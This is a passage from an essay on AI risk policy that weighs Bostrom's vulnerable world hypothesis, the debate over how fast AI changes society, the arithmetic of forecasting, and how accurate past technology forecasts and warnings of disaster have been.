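where N is the number of people able to attempt one, m is the share of them who try that year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Technical progress and falling costs raise N, better defenses lower s, and governments can affect all three. Suppose 100 million people have a model that could help with some kind of attack, one in a million of them tries each year, and 1% of attempts succeed. The result is one successful attack a year. If each of the three numbers could be ten times higher or lower, the result could be anything from one attack in a thousand years to a thousand attacks a year.

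### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known argument of this kind is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't put back a ball it has drawn.

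Bostrom illustrates a possible black ball by imagining that nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In his scenario, anyone can make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government that closed every physics department would only delay the discovery, because students would guess what the ban was hiding and scientists abroad would find it anyway. If the government confiscated glass, pieces would still be scattered everywhere. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities would be destroyed.

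The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

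- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require global cooperation, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act mainly out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

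Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom describes other dangers besides individuals gaining an easy means of mass destruction. A technology could also reward powerful states for striking first, or lead them to take a risk they would all prefer to avoid. For instance, the leaders of the Manhattan Project might have accepted a 1% risk of igniting the atmosphere if they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Release limits address misuse by individuals, but they do little about a race between governments or companies to build superintelligence.

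### Whether some people would always do harm

Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". They might act out of hatred, revenge or delusion, or just to see what would happen. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and can't be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. As evidence that such people exist, Bostrom cites attempts by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group al-Qaeda to get nuclear and biological weapons.

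Reducing the number of people willing to cause devastation with a new technology would help little. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause devastation, since that depends on how many deaths each of them could cause. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude for the number required as about equally likely. Halving the group reduces its size by 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). If the range of possible numbers spans three to six orders of magnitude, that covers 5–10% of it. Bostrom estimates that halving the group would cut this kind of risk by 5% or 10%.

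By the same reasoning, a release limit has to cut the number of people with access by a very large factor. If one person in a million would use a model for mass murder, a billion users would include about 1,000 of them. A group of 10,000 approved users would probably include none, even if the approval process screened nobody out. But that protection ends when an open-weight model with the same ability comes out.

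The strongest objection to Bostrom's figure is that wanting to cause mass destruction is different from being able to. No terrorist group is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon, although some have tried to get one. If people with the worst motives rarely have the skill and patience for a difficult plan, the share of people with both the motive and the ability could be far below one in a million. At one in a billion, there would be about eight such people in the world. Bostrom gives no count or survey that would settle the question. But a capable AI model weakens this objection because it can supply some of the skill.

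In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable to individuals or small groups, and warns against relying too much on governance as the solution.

That warning matters because Bostrom thinks full protection would require extensive surveillance. In one scenario, everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides because he considers them well known. But a forecast that includes only the lives such a system would save omits the risk that a government would use it for tyranny. Barnett weighs the same trade-off in his police-state argument against a long AI ban, but he emphasizes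 the risk of tyranny.

Bostrom also suggests narrower measures. For example, governments could restrict DNA production to a few closely monitored companies that sell it as a service, rather than letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA. AI companies do something similar when they keep a model's weights private and sell supervised access to the model.

### How fast AI changes society

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity did (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Researchers can invent a new AI method quickly, but companies then have to build products with it, and people have to change how they work. After Thomas Edison opened the first central power station, electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures. Factory owners had to redesign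 their buildings and reorganize their workers before electric motors raised productivity.

They see signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

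If change is this gradual, society can notice problems and adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to build resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for policies that restrict who can get powerful AI, including licensing and bans on open-weight models. They argue that such policies concentrate power in a few companies and leave society badly exposed if a restricted model leaks.

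The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the assumption about pace. The project's staff expect AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and to become far more capable than people soon after. They also argue that the most eager users determine how soon AI matters, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. For example, one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, even though hospitals still lacked a good AI tool for predicting sepsis. The users who matter most in the project's scenario are AI companies, politicians and the military, and an AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt them.

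Plan A is based on the view that governments should slow AI development in advance, because they may be too late if they wait for serious harm before acting.

The two sides later wrote a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), which makes it clearer how much depends on when "strong AGI" arrives. They define this as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI is broadly a normal technology until then, and that the normal-technology view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this, because they think such a system would have to learn from slow real-world feedback.

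Slow adoption by businesses is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but it is a poor reason to oppose release limits, because a criminal can use a new model without first reorganizing a company. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain that their argument about misuse rests on the balance between attackers and defenders. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the labor market but still thinks the government should be able to stop companies from selling dangerous models.

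### Forecasts about 20 years apart

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the institute's panel gave much later dates for a similar milestone. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

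| Forecasters | Forecast made | AI has to beat | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |

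The two milestones differ slightly. Lifland and colleagues require AI to outperform more skilled people than the panel does, while the panel's milestone covers every occupation. The panel's medians also assume that the milestone comes this century, and would be later if they allowed for the chance that it doesn't. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. These differences still seem too small to explain a gap of about two decades.

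New evidence can shift a forecast by years. In April 2025, three members of the AI Futures Project had median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November 2025, their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033, and the joint essay said strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, the group gave roughly even odds of something very similar arriving before 2028.

A report from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%.

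AI forecasters have had trouble choosing what to extrapolate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an older method that extrapolated the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. Researchers disagree about how sharply that trend will accelerate, and different answers give "vastly different predictions". In November the group tried several methods, and most of the resulting forecasts had AI surpassing the best human researchers between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods use the same METR estimate or Anthropic's reports about itself.

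Both sides have recently misjudged the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than experts did.

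A decades-long limit imposed in 2026 would have to remain in force after AI became better than the best experts. That would happen within the first few years if Lifland and colleagues are right. If the panel is right, governments would have about 20 years to improve the rules first.

### Cheaper copies and better defenses

Barnett, Narayanan and Kapoor all think falling costs make long-term restrictions hard to maintain. The nuclear bomb is the best counterexample. More than seven decades after Hiroshima, only nine countries had nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties and partly because weapons-grade material is hard to make.

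Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, so restrictions can delay the spread of capabilities by a few months at most. Supporters of Plan A think advanced chips could be that bottleneck. The tests of open-weight models support Kapoor and Narayanan on how quickly a capability spreads today. But developers were free to buy chips and publish weights when those tests were run, so the tests can't show what would happen if the United States and China jointly controlled the chip supply.

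Forecasts also depend on what defenders do with a new technology. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI that finds software flaws to help defenders more than attackers, as long as defenders adopt it. Programs that automatically search for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download many of them. Software makers and security teams made these programs standard defensive tools, helped by having deeper access to their own systems than attackers have.

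But the transition was rough. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that AI could temporarily give attackers the advantage again, especially against schools, hospitals and power grids. For biology, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Those measures work only if an attacker still needs something that a government can watch, and Bostrom's glass-and-battery bomb requires nothing of that kind.

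This forecast is also weak because it relies on Congress, federal agencies, local governments and many private organizations to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe the federal government as sclerotic, so good defenses may be possible but unlikely.

The AI Futures Project adds that defenses built for ordinary criminals would fail against an AI much smarter than its opponents. This objection depends on the fast pace that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. It is also little help in judging whether a human attacker using today's models would beat a well-prepared defender.

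### How a small yearly risk adds up

Forecasters often state a risk per year and then add it up over decades. If the chance of a disaster is h every year, the chance of at least one in n years is

**P = 1 − (1 − h)^n**

If the yearly chance stays at 1%, the total chance over 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. If it starts at 1% and falls steadily, halving every decade, the total is about 12%.

| Yearly chance, starting at 1% | Total over 10 years | Total over 30 years | Total over 100 years |
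|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every decade | 7% | 12% | 14% |
| Stays constant | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| Doubles every decade | 13% | 63% | Nearly 100% |

After ten years, the total risks on the three paths differ by only six percentage points, so a decade without disaster would barely favor one path over another. Over a century, however, humanity has an 86% chance of avoiding disaster if the risk keeps halving, but almost no chance on one of the other paths. With halving, the total risk never rises above about 14%, however long we wait.

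Critics of high long-run estimates, including the philosopher David Thorstad, focus on this sensitivity. A forecaster who multiplies today's risk over centuries assumes that people won't learn to manage it. Thorstad also uses this arithmetic to dispute the claim that reducing the risk now would protect an extremely long future. If the chance of human extinction stayed at 1% a year forever, humanity could expect to last about another 100 years. Eliminating the risk for ten years would add only ten years to that, since the old risk would return afterward.

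Thorstad concludes that the claim holds only if risk is high now but soon falls sharply and stays low, and is not convinced by the usual reasons for expecting this fall. A temporary limit on AI faces the same problem. A ten-year limit achieves much more if researchers use the time to make AI permanently safer, and Plan A depends on their doing so.

On the opposing view, the yearly risk may rise. Bostrom compares each new invention to drawing a ball from an urn. If AI doubled the rate of invention and the chance of a black ball per draw stayed the same, the yearly risk would roughly double. A vulnerability could also be permanent if no defense against it is possible. But faster research would also produce more protective inventions, and Bostrom recommends speeding those up relative to the dangerous ones. Whether the total risk rises or falls depends on whether the protective or the dangerous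 inventions come first, which can't be determined from this arithmetic.

An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe has neither similar past cases nor a precise model, so estimates like the initial 1% are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

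The AI Futures Project responds that nuclear war has the same problem. Two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, but governments still have to prepare for one. That is a good reason to act without a reliable estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate more reliable. If one forecaster puts the risk at 0.1% a year and another at 1%, the risk over 30 years is 3% for the first and 26% for the second, even if both agree that the yearly risk is constant.

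### What happens if nobody acts

Most warnings describe what will happen if institutions stay as they are. Bostrom makes this assumption explicit by limiting his hypothesis to a world that remains in the default condition. One objection is that disasters change institutions, as when the United States expanded federal surveillance after a wave of terrorist attacks with dynamite. Bostrom expects that even a drastic crackdown would win political support after a few cities had been destroyed, though by then it might be too late.

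A forecast of what happens if nobody acts is conditional. A forecast of what will actually happen is unconditional, and it has to include the chance that people respond. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of an AI disaster by 2056 if governments leave AI alone and a 5% chance if they restrict it, and thinks there is a 60% chance that they will. The unconditional forecast is

**0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%**

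If governments restrict AI in 2035 and no disaster has happened by 2056, supporters can say the restriction worked, and critics can call the warning a false alarm. The 30% forecast can't settle the argument, because its condition was never met. Anyone can still score the 15% forecast along with the forecaster's other predictions. But if the forecaster published only "a 30% chance of disaster" without saying which kind of forecast it was, nobody can score it fairly, because the forecaster can treat a disaster as confirmation and the absence of one as proof that people listened.

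Bostrom's hypothesis is even harder to test because it has no date. If civilization is still intact in 2100, the black ball may not have been drawn yet, or governance may have improved enough to prevent the damage. Bostrom presents the hypothesis mainly as a way to think about policy, and it is more useful for that than as a forecast.

The AI Futures Project's dates for 2027 are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues use them to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they persuade enough people, the condition will not hold and nobody will be able to score the forecast.

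Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (2026), shows how to turn those dates into an unconditional forecast. TED-AI is the AI Futures Project's name for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. A panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization, estimated a 19% chance that deliberate slowing would delay TED-AI by at least a year. Adding the panel's estimates to the AI Futures Project's forecast made the median date seven to nine months later.

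The calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI advances quickly or slowly. But rapid progress could frighten governments into acting, or leave them too little time to agree. Either effect would change the result, so a full forecast would have to estimate the chance of a slowdown separately for fast and slow progress.

Some forecasters state in advance the conditions their predictions depend on. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted, for several hypothetical scenarios, how much AI progress would speed up and how that would affect society. Readers can later check which scenarios came true and score only the predictions that apply. The rest will remain untested, so a survey like this needs some scenarios that are likely to happen soon.

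## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Many technology forecasts made between the 1960s and the 1990s have passed their target dates, so they can be checked now, unlike forecasts about 2056. Researchers have checked several large collections of these older forecasts, and the share they judged correct ranges from 14% to 76%. Much of that variation comes from how they checked them.

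### How to score an old forecast

Anyone scoring a forecast first has to find out what the forecaster claimed. Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, traced well-known early predictions about AI back to their sources. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. People often quote this as a failed forecast of human-level AI, but in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

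The claim also has to be falsifiable. Muehlhauser's 2019 review of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy includes a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which anyone can check. It also includes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which is much harder to check because the forecasters didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be.

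A scorer can leave out a vaguely worded forecast, choose one meaning for the vague word, or give partial credit. None of these choices is neutral. Leaving vague forecasts out favors subjects that are easy to measure, and interpreting them means guessing what someone meant decades ago. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, describes a 1964 prediction that by 1984 soldiers would carry a light, rocket-type weapon. The bazooka had been in use since 1942, so the people checking the forecast suspected that they had misread it.

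Mullins counted a forecast as correct if the event missed the predicted date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 1980 for 2000 looks 20 years ahead, so the event could come up to six years early or late, from 1994 to 2006.

This rule allows much larger errors in forecasts of things that change fast than in forecasts of things that change slowly. Suppose the 1980 forecast gives a number for 2000. If the quantity grows by 1% a year, a forecast that is 7% too high fails, because the quantity takes almost seven years to reach the forecast number. If the quantity doubles every two years, a forecast of eight times the actual value passes, because the quantity reaches that number in six years.

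When forecasters give probabilities, a scorer can also check whether they were too confident. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

**(f − x)²**

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For a forecaster who gave a 90% chance:

- The event happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- The event doesn't happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

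Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. But few old technology forecasts included probabilities, so most researchers can report only the share that came true.

### Why the studies disagree

Mullins's employer, Bryce Space and Technology, did its study for Open Philanthropy, which chose 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The team excluded one document that only repeated other people's forecasts. From the other 16, it took 769 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, on subjects from population to spacecraft, and could determine the outcomes of 435. The company had earlier scored about 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department, and *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) reported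 those results.

Two other studies used panels of judges. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 statements about ground warfare around 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether the statements had come true. Richard Albright had eight experts rate 100 predictions from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reviews Albright's results.

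| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology | Up to 10 | Event came within 30% of the predicted time | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology | 11 or more | Same | 14% |
| Mullins | Six subjects | 10 or more | Same | 35% |
| Mullins | Technology only | 10 or more | Same | 37% |
| Albright | Technology | 33 | Judges' average rating said it had happened | 45% |
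| Kott and Perconti | Military technology | 20–30 | A working system existed by 2020 | 76% (average score) |

Kott and Perconti point out that their 76% is far above the 14% that Fye and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. The Army judges asked whether anyone in any technologically advanced country had tested a working system, offered it for sale or put it into at least experimental use, even if no army had bought it. A forecast for 2020 counted as correct if the weapon was ready in 2005, whereas Fye and colleagues could have marked the same forecast wrong because the weapon arrived too early.

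The military sample also includes some nearly opposite predictions. One source expected aircraft to carry lasers that could shoot down other aircraft, and another expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. Whatever happened, one of the two was likely to be about right, which pulls the average for such pairs toward 50%. But Kott and Perconti also turned hedged statements, such as claims that a technology was possible if research went well, into flat predictions, which probably made the forecasters look worse.

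Mullins found that 37% of technology forecasts succeeded, while Fye and colleagues found 14%. The choice of documents probably matters more than the scoring rule, which can't explain the gap because the same company used the same rule both times. In Mullins's sample, 19 of 28 forecasts from one NASA report succeeded (68%), compared with 10 or 11 of about 60 from a 1964 report by the research organization RAND. Mullins also found that forecasts succeeded 48% of the time when they extrapolated measured trends and 16% when they relied on expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND report, so it's unclear whether asking experts is a poor method or the report was just a poor one.

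Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method beat guessing. But the statistical test checked whether methods did worse than guessing, so passing it is not evidence that a method did better. Trend extrapolation, computer models and scenarios scored well above 21%, but expert opinion scored 17% once Mullins had removed extreme cases. The Open Philanthropy review didn't find the 21% benchmark convincing.

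Accuracy may also fall less over longer horizons than people assume, but the evidence conflicts. Fye and colleagues found a steep drop after ten years. In Mullins's sample, the success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20 years. The 30% rule helps distant forecasts because it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a 30-year one.

The most consistent finding is that people forecast information technology better than physical technology. Kott and Perconti's judges gave statements about sensors, communications, command systems and electronic warfare an average accuracy score of 87%, compared with 65% for statements about weapons, vehicles and armor. Albright found that about 80% of forecasts about computing and communications were correct, compared with less than 50% in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts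 about computers and robots were more accurate. Albright suggests that forecasters had a trend to follow, because by 1967 computers had already been getting steadily cheaper and more capable. Kott and Perconti think the reasons are far from obvious.

Albright's best-rated predictions from *The Year 2000* included business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the predictions on their list. Muehlhauser thinks this meant they expected about that share to come true, partly because the book has a separate list of less likely developments, which it puts at roughly even odds. If they had given each of the 100 predictions a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score would be

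**0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45**

They would have done much better by answering 50% to everything.

### The dispute over famous futurists

In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test people who thought about the future but were not famous for getting it right. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The firm Arb Research searched about a third of their nonfiction for predictions and graded them for accuracy and difficulty. Difficulty ran from 1, for things people already generally knew, to 5, for predictions made with no trend to go on.

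Nearly all the predictions looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half right, and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's correct predictions, which were often detailed and not obvious, but much less impressed by Heinlein's, which included a prediction that there would be no time travel. Arb concluded in Leech (2022), *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

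In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), the software engineer Dan Luu looked at a different set of futurists and concluded that their record is quite bad. He put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3%. Luu considers the group's record evidence against current attempts to work out what problems humanity will face in 10 to 50 years.

Part of the disagreement comes from which people were assessed. Karnofsky chose three writers who came up together in a web search. Luu compared how futurists reasoned, and blames Kaku's score on treating quantum technology, computers and biotechnology as solutions to everything. Percentages exist only for futurists who made enough predictions that could be checked. John Naisbitt, who followed trends in newspapers, did better on the big picture, but Luu found his predictions too vague to score. Buckminster Fuller made too few checkable predictions,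 and most of Gerard O'Neill's were about times still too far off.

Scores also depend on how scorers treat easy predictions. Suppose someone makes 40 easy predictions, of which 90% come true, and 60 hard ones, of which 10% do. The overall score is 42%, but it falls to 10% if the scorer drops the easy ones. Arb graded predictions by difficulty to expose this effect, but those grades are judgments too, and Karnofsky disagreed with at least one of them.

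Karnofsky and Luu also asked different questions. Karnofsky asked whether non-obvious predictions sometimes came true, and deliberately didn't ask Arb to measure how confident the writers were. Luu asked whether people should rely on such forecasts now. Asimov's record supports Karnofsky's modest claim that a thoughtful amateur can foresee some surprising things 50 years ahead, but it doesn't show that a reader in 1964 could have told which half of the predictions to believe.

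### Expert forecasts over 25 years

The Open Philanthropy review concluded that it is difficult to learn much from old forecasting exercises, for several reasons besides vague wording. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Nobody had asked other people the same questions at the time, so researchers can't tell hard forecasts from easy ones. Many forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check. Without randomized experiments, researchers also can't tell which methods made forecasts better. The review found no large study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided all these problems, but considered the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock among the closest to doing so.

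*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored probability forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, the last of which came due in 2022. The forecasters, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997, were either specialists in the subject or well-educated generalists. They estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would test and declare a nuclear weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that various borders would change or that a region would successfully secede.

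Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. The first was to always predict no change. The second was to assign every case the base rate that turned out to be right for the period. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, so the second rule had an unfair advantage over the forecasters.

| Brier scores | No change | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
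| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists only matched the base rate at five years but clearly beat it at 10 and 25. On average, they gave a 72% chance over 25 years to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, calls the specialists' success the "surprise finding". The specialists had not just given every country a high chance, since their forecasts above 50% were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

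Specialists and generalists both beat the base rate when forecasting border changes, but specialists did no better than generalists. Accuracy fell about two and a half times faster than for nuclear weapons as the forecast period lengthened. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear proliferation depends on a few things an expert can look up: whether a country has a weapons program, whether it feels threatened, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it. Political scientists have no comparable checklist for predicting when a border will move. In 1997, one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did in 2006.

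The nuclear result is fragile because it depends on only three countries. To test how much was luck, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also acquired nuclear weapons, and the specialists kept their advantage. The researchers also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and allowed them about a minute per country.

The specialists lost their advantage when Tetlock and colleagues calculated how the forecasts would have scored if a nuclear war had happened. In 1997 the specialists had put the chance of one within ten years at 5%, compared with 13% for the generalists. The war would have given the specialists a Brier score of 0.85 and the generalists 0.73, where lower is better. The Brier score penalizes such misses fairly lightly. A forecaster who gave a catastrophe a 1% chance scores 0.98 if it happens, and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81. The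 logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) when an event given probability f happens, gives them 4.6 and 2.3. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for extreme risks because it penalizes confident dismissal much more.

Forecasters also tended to underestimate how fast risk adds up. A constant risk of 20% every five years comes to 67% over 25 years, but most forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave less for later periods than this arithmetic implies. Someone with the same habit who gives an AI restriction a 20% chance of ending within five years will probably be too confident that it will last 25.

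### Whether, when and what society will do

People can forecast very different things about an AI capability. They may predict that a model will be able to break into a well-defended hospital network, that open-weight developers will match it within a year, or that governments will still be restricting such models in 2046.

Claims that a technology will exist have the best record, especially in computing. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser reports the impression that futurists judged what was technically possible far better than the educated opinion of their time, which nearly always underestimated it. But forecasters can score well on the technologies they predicted and still miss the ones that mattered most. Kott and Perconti counted only the technologies their sources had named, though they consider failing to foresee a technology just as serious as making a wrong prediction.

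Predicting when an event will happen is harder than predicting whether it will. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's main analysis, 236 (56%) had come true at some point, but only 152 (36%) had come true close to the predicted date. The average error was about five years for trend extrapolation and models, and ten years for expert opinion. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Mullins's data support the finding about quantitative methods but not the one about experts, since only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true at any time, compared with 52 of 78 based on measured trends.

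Both studies found that forecasters were about as likely to predict events too early as too late, whereas Muehlhauser thinks futurists usually expect technology too soon. The difference may come from forecasts that haven't come true. We can't calculate how many years early a forecast was until the event happens, so the average error leaves out the most over-optimistic predictions.

Planning depends on when a technology will exist as well as whether it will. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott (2019) argues that the US Army should have foreseen in the 1990s that the technology for its failed Future Combat System was decades away. That would have been a forecast about timing, and the 76% success rate is little evidence of how well anyone could have made it.

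Researchers have tested forecasts of society's response to technology much less often, and these forecasts have mostly been less accurate. In Mullins's study, economic forecasts succeeded 18% of the time, the lowest rate of any subject. Muehlhauser found that futurists, like everyone else, showed little ability to predict a technology's long-term social effects or which inventions would sell. Forecasters did better in one small study. In 1981 they predicted that nine developments in mental health care would occur by 2011 and that nine others wouldn't, and they were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

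How long a restriction lasts depends largely on how society responds, and Tetlock's earlier research comes closest to testing how well people can predict that. Over periods of up to about five years, experts had trouble beating base rates when forecasting policy changes, and specialists struggled to do better than people from other fields.

None of these studies separately scored predictions of how long a law or a company's rule would last. An expert's confidence that AI limits will last for decades, or collapse within a few years, therefore deserves little weight unless the expert can explain why AI limits should differ from earlier cases. Those cases include computer export limits, which changed every year or two, and referendum laws, which mostly survived a century.

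## What past warnings about dangerous technologies can and cannot show

Opponents of AI restrictions often cite the record of people who predicted disaster, which they consider even worse than the record of forecasters in general. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, gives four examples:

- In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, thinking of nuclear war, put the odds at "about three to one against" humanity surviving the century.
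- In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that famine would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s.
- In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, expected 75% of animal species to die out before 2000.
- In 2002 the geologist Colin Campbell predicted that oil production would peak around 2022, leading to war, starvation and possibly human extinction.

Bailey, who writes for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, infers that people should take fears about AI with a grain of salt. The argument has three steps:

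1. Past warnings of catastrophe were mostly wrong.
2. Warnings about AI resemble them.
3. Warnings about AI are therefore probably wrong.

Bailey chose these four predictions because they failed, so they can't show how often such warnings fail. Only Russell's was about a dangerous technology; the others were about population growth, vanishing species and a shortage of oil. A prediction of disaster can also fail either because there was no danger or because people heeded the warning.

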